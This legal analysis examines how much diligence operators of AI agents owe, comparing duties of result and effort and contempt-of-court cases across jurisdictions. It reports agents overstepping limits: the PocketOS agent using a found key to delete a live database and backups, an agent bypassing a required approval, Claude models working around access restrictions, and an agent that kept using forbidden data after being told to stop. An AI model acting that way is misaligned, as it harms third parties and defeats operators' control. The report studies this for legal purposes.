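# The standard of diligence owed by operators of autonomous AI agents

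## The question and the terms it needs

People and firms increasingly give work to AI agents, software that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser or an email account. An agent's operator, the person or firm that sets it to work, can tell it what it must not do, but sometimes the agent does it anyway. When someone then suffers a loss, or a court finds that its order has had no effect, the operator answers that its instructions were clear and that it did what it could. Lawyers and policymakers disagree about how much that answer should count. An operator might have to show that the harm did not happen, or only that it took all reasonable steps to prevent it, or something in between.

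An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, shows how such a dispute can start. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem, found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage that turned out to hold the live data. Jer Crane, the founder, wrote that PocketOS had run the best model on sale and had configured it with explicit safety rules, which is a claim of reasonable effort. A critic could reply, from the same account, that the agent could read a file containing a working key and that the backups were stored where the same command could erase them. Crane says the cloud host, Railway, also allowed the deletion without asking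 for confirmation. Railway says it has since restored the data.

Even with better precautions, some such cases would remain. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), records the views of a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community. The group thought an agent could cause harm even if every firm involved took reasonable care. It heard of an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix. The hardest part of the question is probably who should bear the loss when nobody was careless, and the competing standards differ most on this point.

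### Agents and the parties around them

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. In this report, it means an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools such as browsers, mail or code, with little human involvement. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses a similar definition. Most current agents have a language model at the centre. The model breaks a goal into smaller tasks and chooses a tool for the next one. Software then carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which chooses again. Nobody can fully predict the model's choices, but the software around it is mostly conventional code and can include fixed rules about what the agent may access.

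An operator can forbid an action in two ways. It can write the prohibition into the agent's instructions, which influences the model's choices but does not guarantee them. It can also withhold the password the action requires, so that the action should fail whatever the model chooses. Withholding access can go wrong too, as PocketOS found when its agent picked up a key from a file unrelated to the task.

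IMDA lists seven kinds of actor around an agent, but this report mainly concerns four roles. The operator puts the agent to work, sets its permissions and can change or withdraw them; the EU AI Act's term for a professional operator is "deployer". The developer trains the model the agent runs on. The user gives the agent its day-to-day tasks, and in a small firm is often the operator or one of its employees. The injured third party is an outsider who suffers the loss. The developer, operator and user can divide the risk among themselves by contract, but the third party ordinarily cannot enforce those contracts and may struggle to find out which firm controlled the part of the system that failed.

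An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued and owns nothing from which to pay damages. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", although Kolt points out that its drafters qualified this with the words "at present".

Punishing agents would also achieve little. Fines and prison deter people because people value money and freedom, which agents do not value by default. Kolt warns that training them to do so could backfire, because an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Much of the harm also comes from incompetence, which the threat of punishment does not fix.

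That leaves the people and firms behind the agent. When an agent follows its instructions, courts can "look through" it, in IMDA's phrase, and treat the act as intended by whoever gave the instructions. When the agent departs from its instructions, courts have no such intention to rely on, so liability needs another basis.

### The wholesaler's purchasing agent

Suppose a small wholesaler runs a purchasing agent that can send mail, place orders and log in to suppliers' sites. The wholesaler has explicitly told it never to enter restricted systems. While working on an order, the agent enters a supplier's restricted system anyway and causes a $2 million loss. The wholesaler is the operator and the supplier is the injured third party. The developer is the AI company whose model the agent runs on, and the user is the employee who asked for the order.

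The case is fictional but plausible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. Those models were taking security tests without the usual safeguards, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, so the incidents are weak evidence about a purchasing agent doing routine work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is more relevant because it includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of those cases as minimal, so the size of the wholesaler's loss is more speculative than the agent's conduct.

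We don't know whether the wholesaler tested the agent for weeks or switched it on the same afternoon, whether it left supplier passwords where the agent could read them, or whether anybody was watching the logs. These facts decide the case under some standards and make no difference under others.

### Duties of result and duties of effort

A party breaks a duty of result whenever the forbidden outcome occurs or the promised one does not, however much effort it made. It breaks a duty of effort only if it did less than it should have. The distinction comes from contract law. *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens* credits it to Demogue, a French scholar writing in the early twentieth century. UNIDROIT (2016), an international institute that works to harmonise private law, includes both duties in its principles for commercial contracts.

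*Unidroit Principles for International Contracts*, a 1993 draft commentary by Fontaine, gives everyday examples. A firm that promises to deliver 20 tons of steel on June 30 owes a result, and if the steel does not arrive, the firm has failed to perform. A distributor that promises its best efforts to expand a product's sales owes effort. It must advertise, visit customers and do whatever else a reasonable firm in its place would do, but if it does all that and sales do not grow, it has kept its promise.

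The two duties are closer than this suggests. A duty of result still allows a few excuses, such as force majeure, an overwhelming event outside the party's control. A duty of effort requires more than sincerity. The party must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances, and Fontaine adds that a specialised firm, chosen for its expertise, owes more than a less sophisticated one. On that reasoning, a small wholesaler might owe the supplier less than a bank running the same agent would.

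The choice of duty can decide a case by itself. The University of Texas School of Law publishes a translated French ruling about a patient whose knee joint became infected after a radiologist examined it in 1987. The lower court dismissed the claim because a doctor owes only effort and the patient had not proved fault. The reviewing court started from the rule that a doctor owes a result for hospital infections and can avoid liability only by proving an external cause.

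Fontaine lists several considerations for deciding which duty a contract imposes, including the wording, the price and the degree of risk. Nobody expects a space agency to guarantee that a satellite will reach orbit when 22% of its past launches have failed. If agents are known to break their instructions occasionally, the same reasoning seems to favour a duty of effort. But the satellite's owner accepted the risk of failure when it signed the contract. The supplier did not accept any such risk, and the wholesaler could have placed its orders by hand. Contract law is useful for defining the two duties, but it gives much less help in deciding which one an operator owes to a stranger.

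### Negligence, strict liability and presumed fault

Tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, contains a similar contrast. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Under the common-law version that IMDA sets out, the supplier would have to show that the wholesaler owed it a duty of care, that the wholesaler fell below the required standard, that this failure caused the loss, and that the type of loss was reasonably foreseeable. The wholesaler could not escape liability merely because nobody had imagined this particular break-in, since courts generally consider whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened. Causation may give the wholesaler a better defence. If the supplier's complaint is that the instructions were too weak, and the agent would have disregarded stronger ones too, the weak instructions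 did not cause the loss.

Strict liability is liability for harm caused, without proof of carelessness. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Under the rule from that case, a landowner is liable for the escape of a dangerous thing from the land even without negligence. Some members of IMDA's group saw a useful analogy with an agent that behaves unexpectedly, but others were wary of classing agents as dangerous things. For the wholesaler, strict liability would work much like a duty of result. The supplier would still have to show that the agent caused the loss, but the wholesaler's testing and instructions would be irrelevant.

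Presumed fault sits between the two. The operator is liable unless it proves that it took the required care. The standard of care can be the same as in negligence, with only the burden of proof reversed. That reversal matters because the wholesaler has the agent's logs, instructions and permission records, while the supplier may know little more than that something got in. Some members of IMDA's group thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what went wrong inside a machine-learning system. If the logs are missing or nobody can make sense of them, the supplier loses under negligence but wins under presumed fault.

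### Why contempt of court is a useful starting point

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A temporary restraining order is a short-lived injunction. An agent cannot be a party to a case, so the court directs the order to the firm behind it. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes a dispute in which a court ordered Perplexity, an AI company, to stop using AI agents to access Amazon's protected computer systems. The users' permission did not change the result at that preliminary stage.

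Civil contempt is a court's finding that a party broke its order, and courts use it to force compliance or to compensate the other side. A judge may first order the party to "show cause", or explain why the court should not find it in contempt. Lathrop GPM's *California federal court orders hospitality franchisor to show cause regarding civil contempt* reports such an order from April 2026, after a franchisor failed to release $406,958 in reservation proceeds.

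Contempt cases are relevant here because judges have long had to decide in them when a failed attempt at control is an excuse. A party often argues that it cannot do what the court ordered, which lawyers call the inability defence. The judge must then decide whether the party made enough effort. The usual measure is reasonable diligence, the effort a court expects of a party who seriously means to achieve what the order requires. The judge must also ask whether the party caused its own inability, because courts generally reject self-induced inability as an excuse.

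Agents raise these problems in a new form. An operator may issue a stop command and find that something keeps running. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) describes a case in which this happened and a judge found that the defendants had violated a restraining order. Or suppose the wholesaler's supplier has obtained an injunction against any further entry, and the agent enters again. A court would want to know about the agent's controllability, meaning how far the wholesaler could limit, watch, correct and stop it. It would also consider the wholesaler's stop capacity, meaning the tested ability to halt the agent and its pending actions.

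The comparison is limited because a party under an injunction has received a specific command from a judge, and therefore a specific warning. In the original version of the case, the wholesaler had no such warning, only the general duties that any business owes to others. Contempt cases can show how judges distinguish a serious effort from a nominal one, but they do not establish that every operator should face the same demands before a court has issued an order.

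There are three main positions on the liability of agent operators. The strictest is that an operator should be liable for the result, however much care it took. The most lenient is that an operator owes only reasonable diligence, so the injured party must prove a lapse. The intermediate position is that an operator should be liable unless it can prove it was diligent.

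## How contempt law treats a party that tried to obey and failed

American civil contempt law seems closest to the intermediate position, though contempt law does not match any of the three exactly. The argument starts with the fact that the order required something that did not happen. The party under the order can then try to show that it made a serious effort, and it normally has to bring the evidence itself. If the judge agrees, there is usually no contempt. Some other countries give effort much less weight.

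Judges have less reason to consider motive in civil contempt than in criminal contempt, partly because the two have different purposes. Criminal contempt punishes a party for what it did, while civil contempt aims at compliance and compensation. Even a daily fine paid to the court is civil if the party can end it by doing what the order requires, as Judge Russell (1989) wrote in *United States v. Darwin Construction Company, Inc*.

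### What the complaining party must prove

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set out a widely cited test in *King v. Allied Vision* (1995). The complaining party must show that the order was clear and unambiguous, prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence, and show that the other party did not diligently attempt to comply in a reasonable manner. "Clear and convincing" is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, which requires a claimant to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true.

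If the wholesaler's supplier had an injunction against any entry into its restricted system, the first two elements would probably be easy to establish. The order would be clear, and the supplier's access records might prove the entry, so the parties would mostly argue about diligence.

The procedure moves in stages, which gives a party several chances to comply before it pays anything. Judge Young (1988) describes three stages in *United States v. Darwin Const. Co., Inc*, his trial-court opinion in the same tax-records dispute. First, the court issues an order. If the party disobeys, the court finds it in contempt and threatens a specific penalty. If the party still does not comply, the court collects the penalty.

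At a contempt hearing in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, the burden of producing evidence shifts once the complaining party has proved a breach. The other party must then produce evidence that explains the breach (Judge Edmondson, *Chairs v. Burgess*, 1998). The Second Circuit's wording instead lists a lack of diligence among the things the complaining party must show. The difference is probably smaller in practice, since the party under the order usually holds the records of what it did.

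### Why good intentions are not enough

The leading authority on intention is *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949). A court had ordered a company to obey federal rules on wages, overtime and record-keeping. The company then paid its employees under schemes that broke those rules, and pointed out that the order had never mentioned them. The Supreme Court held that a lack of wilfulness does not excuse civil contempt, because civil contempt is remedial and the party's intent therefore does not matter. The Court added that the company could have asked the trial judge to clarify or modify the order.

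Read literally, *McComb* could impose something close to a duty of result. Lower courts have mostly not read it that way, but they disagree about how much good faith should count. Young listed several appeals courts that treat wilfulness as irrelevant and others that accept good faith as a defence. He did not have to choose between the two approaches because he found no good faith on the facts.

Separating intention from effort resolves much of the apparent conflict. A party can sincerely want to obey and still do very little to comply. In *Aspira of New York, Inc. v. Board of Ed*, Judge Frankel (1976) held that a violation need not be wilful to be contempt, but that missed goals alone did not justify a finding of contempt. He asked whether the defendants had been "reasonably diligent and energetic" in attempting what the court ordered. On that approach, an operator's written instruction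 to its agent would be good evidence of what the operator wanted, but it would count as one step towards compliance, and the judge would still ask what other steps the operator had taken.

### Doubt about what the order means

A party may also fail because it misread the order. *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) concerned a man whose bankruptcy had ended in a discharge, an order that releases a debtor from old debts. His opponents in an earlier lawsuit then pursued him for legal fees, believing that the discharge did not cover those fees. The bankruptcy court applied a standard close to strict liability, under which it was enough that the opponents knew of the discharge and intended the acts that violated it. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that a sincere belief protected them even if it was unreasonable.

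The Supreme Court rejected both standards. A court may find civil contempt when there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct. The test is objective, so an honest but unreasonable reading does not excuse a party, although honesty may reduce the sanction. *Taggart* would help the wholesaler if the injunction forbade "access" to the supplier's price list and the agent had read a copy on another website, but not if the wholesaler understood the order and lost control of the agent.

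The question of how clear an order must be is now before the Supreme Court again. In 2021 a California judge ordered Apple to stop prohibiting app developers from using buttons, links or other "calls to action" that led customers to pay outside its App Store. Apple then permitted the links but restricted their design and charged a 27% commission on the resulting purchases. According to Judge Smith (2025) in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, Apple set that rate by deducting 3% for payment processing from its usual 30% commission, although it believed the reduction was too small to persuade many developers to use the links. A developer's own processing costs would exceed 3%, so a sale through a link would cost it more than a sale through Apple. Apple also calculated how many customers would have to abandon their purchases midway before developers lost money by using the links.

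The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025. It held that the commission had a prohibitive effect and so violated the injunction. Two of the design restrictions violated the letter of the order, and others violated its implicit command not to take action designed to defeat it. The court sent part of the remedy back because the ban on any commission, as written, did not qualify as a civil contempt sanction.

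The question before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) is whether a court may find contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when its text does not address the conduct, or only when the order "clearly and unambiguously proscribes the precise conduct at issue". Apple argues that some appeals courts already confine themselves to the "four corners" of an order, but Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order* notes that Epic denies the appeals courts are split. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, took neither party's side but agreed with Apple that violating the spirit of an order is not the right standard, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026).

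Epic has answered that Apple's rule would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (Law360, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). A coalition led by Utah wants the ruling to stand (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). The U.S. Supreme Court has scheduled the argument for January 11, 2027 (*October Term 2026 For the Session Beginning January 11, 2027*).

Apple's conduct was deliberate, so the decision may reveal little about a party that honestly tried to obey. It could still matter to operators, because an agent whose route is blocked may find another that nobody thought to forbid. If Apple wins, an operator could more easily argue that the order did not cover the new route, and people seeking orders would have to describe the forbidden conduct in more detail.

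### New York's schools: reminders without control

The *Aspira* case is probably the most useful account of diligence here, because the defendants depended on others to do the work. In August 1974, New York City's Board of Education agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce as an order. The decree required a bilingual programme for all eligible Hispanic students by September 1975, with language tests, qualified teachers and regular reports. In late December 1975, more than half of the eligible elementary and junior high school students were receiving none of it. That share was 0% in one district and 100% in another.

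Community districts ran those schools and hired the teachers. The Board's officials knew that enough qualified teachers were available and that many districts were not hiring them. For months they sent the districts reminders. The Chancellor, who headed the school system, could take over a district that disobeyed. He did not threaten to do so until December 29, a week after the students' lawyers had started contempt proceedings. Frankel compared this with the Chancellor's handling of a union agreement that shortened the school day, when he threatened twelve slow districts within a month and a half and took over five.

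The Board had also made little effort to find out what was happening. When its personnel office sent teachers to a district, nobody told the office running the programme whether the district had hired them. In December, compliance reports were still missing for over 100 schools. A senior official complained in an internal memo that no meeting with all the superintendents since September had spent more than 15 minutes on the decree.

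The judge found contempt because of failures of "diligence, effective control, and steadfast purpose". He did not expect perfection, and he took account of tight budgets, a teachers' strike and the difficulty of running a decentralised system. The consequences were mild. He declared that the defendants had been in contempt and awarded the students their legal costs. He put off deciding whether to appoint a receiver, an outsider who would run the programme for the court.

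An instruction to an agent resembles one of the Board's reminders, since both depend on the recipient to carry them out. Frankel was more interested in the powers the Board held and had not used. The nearest equivalent to taking over a district would be withdrawing an agent's permissions. The comparison is imperfect because the district officials were people who understood the threat and could respond to it. But Frankel thought the districts' independence made supervision more necessary rather than providing an excuse, given that the Chancellor never claimed to lack the authority to make them comply.

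### Darwin Construction: nine boxes nobody checked

In May 1985 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, demanded business records from Darwin Construction while investigating its president and sole shareholder. The company resisted for a year, mainly arguing that producing the records might incriminate him. On June 23, 1986, the court ordered it to produce 25 categories of records covering 1980 to 1983 or pay $5,000 a day.

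Darwin's comptroller and a lawyer delivered nine boxes the next day and left without waiting for anyone to check them against the list. The comptroller later admitted that he knew only what was marked on the outside of the boxes. An IRS investigator found documents missing from 12 of the 25 categories. After she told the company, the comptroller spent a weekend searching misplaced boxes in back rooms during an office move. Darwin produced what he found on June 30.

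The government wanted nine days of fines, but Young allowed six, or $30,000. Darwin argued that it had left the documents out by accident. Young considered an accidental omission excusable only if the party had taken "all reasonable steps" to comply, and he did not excuse Darwin just because only a few items were missing. He imposed no fine for the last three days, when Darwin had already supplied the information in a different form and the IRS was still sorting through it.

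On appeal Russell agreed that Darwin had not taken all reasonable steps, but removed the two weekend days and cut the fine to $20,000. He rejected the complaint that the trial judge had demanded perfect compliance. That seems right on the facts, because Darwin had left out an easy step, which was to have somebody open the boxes and compare them with the list.

### Alabama's prisoners: too many orders at once

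*Chairs v. Burgess* was more favourable to the party that failed. A 1986 consent decree required Alabama to move state prisoners out of the Morgan County Jail within 30 days of receiving their conviction and sentencing papers. In February 1997 the county complained that 32 prisoners were overdue for transfer. The state argued that its prisons were full, but it moved 30 of the 32 before the hearing in March.

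The trial judge took those transfers as proof that the state could have complied all along. The judge ordered marshals to detain the state's prison commissioner, or someone in his place, until the state obeyed, and charged the state $23 for each day it left a prisoner in the jail in breach of the decree. A lawyer for the state volunteered to take the commissioner's place and spent a few hours in custody.

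The appeals court set the contempt finding aside. Edmondson held that a party can be unable to comply even though compliance is possible, but the party must show that it made "in good faith all reasonable efforts to comply". The trial judge should also have heard evidence about the state's other obligations. One blanket order contained 67 orders to remove prisoners from county jails, and there were another 25 individual orders. Giving a bed to a Morgan County prisoner might therefore have meant violating an order about someone else.

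This did not clear the state, and the case went back to the trial court. Edmondson warned that a party under several orders could not do little to obey each one and then blame the others for its failures. He was firmer about the daily fines for future breaches, writing that they must never impose "absolutely strict liability" because the state might later have a good excuse. That remark was not necessary to the decision, but it is an unusually direct statement that contempt law should take effort into account.

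### What the three cases have in common

In each dispute, the trial judge inferred from what happened after someone complained that the party could have done more earlier. New York's schools improved rapidly once the contempt proceedings began. By May 1976, about 75% of eligible students in the community districts were receiving the full programme, and Frankel treated this progress as evidence that the earlier inattention had no justification. Young reasoned that if documents could be found over a weekend, the company could have found them before. An appeals court rejected this reasoning only in the Alabama case.

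The difference is probably what each party had to give up to make the late effort. Darwin's search took one employee's weekend and apparently displaced nothing important. Alabama may have found room for 30 prisoners by leaving others where they should not have been. An operator that closes a security gap the day after an incident should expect the Darwin argument. Its best reply would be evidence that the fix was expensive, harmful to other obligations or unknown at the time.

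Courts are more consistent in their reasoning than in how they word the standard. Some judges ask for "all reasonable efforts" and others for reasonable diligence. In *Aspira* the defendants themselves quoted the phrase "the utmost diligence" from another case, and the judge said he was not necessarily insisting on the utmost. Edmondson uses "all reasonable steps" and "reasonable diligence" as if they were interchangeable, although the first sounds stricter, because a party could miss one sensible precaution and still be diligent overall.

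Diligence also includes telling the court about problems early. New York's decree required the Board's lawyers to warn the students' lawyers when the Board was likely to miss a deadline, but they did not. Alabama asked the court to modify its decree only two days before the contempt hearing, when the decree was eleven years old. A party that asks for changes before it has broken the order is in a much better position, because the request is evidence that it took the order seriously.

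### The inability defence and who must produce evidence

A party that cannot comply is in a different position from one that could have tried harder, because fining or jailing it until it complies serves no purpose. *United States v. Rylander* (1983) confirms that a party may plead a present inability to comply, but it must produce evidence. Rylander faced an IRS demand for company records. He said he did not have them, then relied on his right against self-incrimination to avoid questions about them. The Supreme Court held that his silence, even if he was entitled to it, could not take the place of evidence. It also held that he could not use the contempt hearing to challenge the basis of the original order.

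*Rylander* imposes a burden of production, which means the party has to put forward some evidence. That is a lighter task than persuading the judge when the evidence is evenly balanced. American contempt law is therefore not quite the same as presumed fault, under which the operator would have to prove its case. But courts expect detail. Edmondson requires more than a "mere assertion" of inability, and Frankel thought a party should show inability "categorically and in detail", at least where it had agreed to the obligations.

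Inability has two meanings in these cases. In *Rylander*, it means that the party does not have the records now. In *Chairs v. Burgess*, it is largely a judgement about effort, and a party that could have complied only by seriously neglecting its other duties may still count as unable. For an operator, present inability would matter most when an agent is still running and the court is considering daily fines. It is much less clear that present inability should also defeat a claim for losses the agent has already caused, because compensation does not depend on what the operator can do now.

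### When a party causes its own inability

*FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999) is the best-known case on self-induced inability, although it did not settle the question. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, sued a married couple, the Andersons, over a fraudulent investment scheme. A court ordered them to bring their foreign assets back to the United States. The couple had put millions of dollars in a Cook Islands trust, with themselves and a local company as trustees. When they asked the company to return the money, it refused on the ground that the court's order was an "event of duress" under the terms of the trust, and it removed them as trustees.

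The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding against the Andersons, for which the trial judge had jailed them, although they appeared to have done what the court asked and been stopped by a third party. It thought the third party's refusal was the intended result of the trust the couple had set up in 1995, well before the order. It did not have to decide whether such inability could ever be a defence, because it accepted the trial judge's finding that the couple still controlled the trust. As the trust's "protectors", they could determine whether an event of duress had occurred. The court added that a party relying on such a trust should face a particularly high burden of proof, because its attempts to comply might be a charade.

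The Eleventh Circuit went further in *In re Lawrence* (2002), another case about an offshore trust. It held that a debtor who is responsible for his own inability to comply cannot use that inability as a defence.

Darwin's dispute raised the same problem in a milder form. The company said it could not produce its records until its president gave them up. Russell replied that the president held them for the company and that, if producing them would have incriminated him, the company had a duty to get them back. The company had also known about the demand for over a year. It had left its records where it could not easily reach them, though it had no elaborate scheme for defeating the court.

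It is unclear whether these cases apply to a party that was only careless. Suppose the wholesaler let its agent open accounts with outside services, using passwords that nobody at the firm recorded. An injunction then requires the wholesaler to stop all automated orders to the supplier, but it cannot close the accounts. The Andersons planned to be unable to comply, whereas the wholesaler was careless before any order existed. *Lawrence* also involved a deliberate arrangement, so the wholesaler could argue that its rule should not extend to carelessness.

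The supplier could reasonably answer that the rule in *Lawrence* depends on responsibility for the inability, and that the wholesaler was responsible. If courts accepted the wholesaler's excuse, the operator with the worst records would have the best defence, and operators would have less incentive to pay for control in advance. The wholesaler's position would be even worse if it had lost the passwords after receiving the order, because by then it had a specific duty to keep itself able to comply. A court seems more likely to reject the excuse than to accept it, but none of these decisions settles the point for a party that was careless before any order existed.

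### How other legal systems answer

English courts give effort less weight than the courts did in the American cases. In *Re Supply of Ready Mixed Concrete (No 2)* (1995), concrete companies were under court orders not to operate price-fixing and market-sharing agreements. Management had told employees not to make such agreements and had taken steps to enforce this. Some local managers made one anyway, without their superiors' knowledge. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held the company before it in contempt.

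A company can act only through people, so when an employee does forbidden business in the course of the job, the company has done it, even if the company had prohibited it. Otherwise a company could profit from an unlawful agreement and avoid responsibility by showing that somebody senior had banned it. The care that management took is relevant to the size of the fine.

This decision is probably the closest human parallel to an agent that disregards its instructions, and it is unfavorable to the operator. It should be read with caution, though, because it rests on rules that attribute an employee's acts to the employer, and an agent is not an employee. English courts also require proof of contempt beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the American one, so the complaining party has more to prove before the firm is held strictly liable.

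Canadian law leaves more to the judge. In *Carey v. Laiken* (2015), a lawyer accepted money in trust from a client whose assets a court had frozen, then returned most of it to the client. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld a finding of contempt against him. The complaining party must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the order was clear, that the other party actually knew of it, and that the other party intentionally did what it prohibited or failed to do what it required. It need not prove an intention to disobey. Even then, a judge may decline to find contempt if the party took reasonable steps in good faith, but diligence does not entitle the party to that leniency. An operator might also argue that it never intentionally did the forbidden act because the agent did it, but that argument did not arise in *Carey*.

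German law requires fault before a court can penalise a party for breaking an order to refrain from something. Under section 890 of the code of civil procedure, a court that has threatened a penalty in advance may impose a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or detention. The section does not mention fault, but the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1966 that the penalty is a form of punishment and so requires it. Negligence is enough. A company is responsible for the fault of its own leadership, which includes poor organisation and supervision. German courts generally expect a company to tell its staff about the order and check that they are obeying it. A company that did both could escape a penalty in Germany for an employee's disobedience that would put it in contempt in England.

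Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg share a uniform law on penalty payments, sums that a court sets in advance for each breach or each day of delay. The penalty becomes due when the breach occurs, but the party can then ask the court to cancel, suspend or reduce it because compliance was impossible. In 1986 the Benelux Court of Justice held that "impossible" includes cases where it would be unreasonable to demand more effort and care than the party has shown. In the Alabama case, the Eleventh Circuit similarly interpreted a word that sounds absolute in terms of reasonable effort.

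These systems differ in procedure as well as in which excuses they accept, so ranking them from strict to lenient would be misleading. The table compares how each treats a party that tried to obey.

| Legal system | What the court accepts as an excuse | What it does not accept |
|---|---|---|
| United States (civil contempt) | Reasonable diligence or all reasonable efforts; present inability, if the party produces evidence; fair doubt about what the order means | Good intentions alone; usually, inability the party brought about itself |
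| England | Very little once an employee has broken the order in the course of the job; care can reduce the fine | Clear instructions that the employee disobeyed |
| Canada | Reasonable steps in good faith, at the judge's discretion | The absence of any intention to disobey |
| Germany (section 890) | The absence of intention and negligence, including in organisation and supervision | An instruction to staff without any check on compliance |
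| Benelux countries | Impossibility, where demanding more effort and care would be unreasonable | Failure that reasonable further effort could have avoided |

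## Court orders broken by automated systems and AI agents

Courts have only begun to apply these rules to AI agents. The order against Perplexity might have become an early test, but stays kept it from taking effect during the appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then reversed it, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). *Capconvert v. Brown*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California, is a more useful case. After receiving a court order, the defendant told his agent to stop, as many operators probably would.

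### Capconvert v. Brown

Capconvert, a search marketing agency, alleges that its former employee Benjamin Brown secretly began building a competitor, Signyl, while still working at Capconvert, and used Capconvert's trade secrets to develop Signyl's machine-learning models. Shortly after suing, Capconvert obtained a temporary restraining order. According to Faegre Drinker, the order told the defendants not to use, share or interact with Capconvert's information. The same ban covered every bot or AI agent that they had built, trained or prompted with the help of that information or by referring to it.

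Capconvert later asked the court to order the defendants to show cause why it should not hold them in contempt. Its expert said that the AI assistants behind Signyl's models still had access to Capconvert's information after the order. Brown admitted that the agents had kept using it but denied that this was his own conduct. He said he had told the agent to "Stop working" and to "DISABLE ALL CRONS" (crons are jobs that a computer starts automatically at set times). He described what remained as a "background process remaining alive" and some "stop-work and residual self-audit artifacts".

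This explanation is technically plausible, because cancelling a scheduled job prevents it from starting again but does not normally end a program that is already running. However, Brown gave both commands to the agent itself, so they were only further instructions. Cutting off the agent's access to the files would probably have been more reliable.

On July 28, 2026, a magistrate judge rejected the distinction between Brown's acts and his agent's, writing that it "rings hollow". Brown had to avoid using any agent that had previously used Capconvert's data, and he had used one. He also argued that he was "merely a lay person", but the judge answered that nothing in the record suggested he had asked a technical expert whether his way of complying would be good enough. The judge called it "self-evidently problematic" for a party to make a technical argument about compliance while admitting that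 he lacked technical expertise.

According to Faegre Drinker's account, the magistrate judge found that the defendants had violated the restraining order but did not hold Brown in contempt for what the agent did. The judge separately ordered the defendants to show cause for resisting a forensic examination of one of Brown's devices. The account implies, but does not state, that there was a similar order about the agents. In federal civil cases, a magistrate judge usually cannot hold someone in contempt unless the parties have agreed that the magistrate may decide the whole case. Otherwise, the magistrate certifies the facts and a district judge decides. Brown may therefore still be able to argue that he was diligent.

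Brown would have difficulty showing that he was diligent. In the tax-records dispute described earlier, Darwin's staff delivered nine boxes without opening them. Brown similarly sent two commands and, as far as the ruling shows, had nobody qualified confirm that they had worked. His lack of expertise might excuse his not knowing how to stop a background process, but it does not explain why he did not ask someone who knew. For a small firm, getting that help could mean paying a consultant within days of receiving an order.

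The ruling's reach is less clear. Faegre Drinker draws the broad lesson that courts may treat an agent's use of information as the party's own, whatever the party told the agent. A narrower reading seems safer. This order banned the use of certain agents, so leaving one running was itself a violation, and the judge did not need a general theory of when an agent's acts count as the party's own. If the order had only barred Brown from using Capconvert's files, he could have argued more convincingly that the agent had acted against his wishes, though the English concrete case suggests that this argument can also fail.

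### Creditors who blamed the computer

Bankruptcy courts have long heard Brown's argument. In the United States, filing for bankruptcy triggers an "automatic stay" that bars most creditors from trying to collect what the filer owes. The stay comes from a statute, so no judge has to issue it, but it works much like an injunction. An individual injured by a creditor's "willful" violation can recover damages and legal costs. Some creditors' billing systems kept producing demands despite the stay, and the creditors said that nobody had meant to send them.

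Courts have generally rejected creditors' attempts to blame computers for violating a bankruptcy stay. In *In re McCormack* (1996), a bankruptcy court in New Hampshire rejected this excuse from a mortgage lender, reasoning that people still controlled the machine and could have changed its programming. An appellate panel in the First Circuit took a similar view in *Rijos v. Banco Bilbao Vizcaya* (2001). To find a violation "willful", most courts require only that the creditor knew about the bankruptcy and intended the act that violated the stay. A firm that sets up a system to send demands intends, in this sense, to send them.

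A creditor does not act wilfully if its computer sends a letter before the creditor has heard about the bankruptcy. Once it has heard, it must pass the news to whatever system sends the letters. If a bank's legal department knows about the filing but its billing system keeps sending letters, the bank has a problem of internal organisation, much like the one at New York's Board of Education, where one office did not tell another whether districts had hired the teachers.

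These cases apply only partly to AI agents. A billing program follows its code, so a lender can usually fix the problem by marking an account or changing a rule. An operator cannot edit a language model's choices that way, but it can change the model's permissions and the conventional software around it. An operator that left those alone is in roughly the lender's position, while one that restricted them carefully, and whose agent still got around the restrictions, has a better argument than the lender had.

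The standard for the automatic stay is also stricter than the one for most court orders. In *Taggart*, the Supreme Court refused to apply that standard to discharge orders, because the stay's statutory wording and purpose are different. The billing cases are therefore good authority for attributing a machine's acts to someone, but weaker authority on how much effort should excuse the firm that uses the machine.

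### Ordering a machine to abstain

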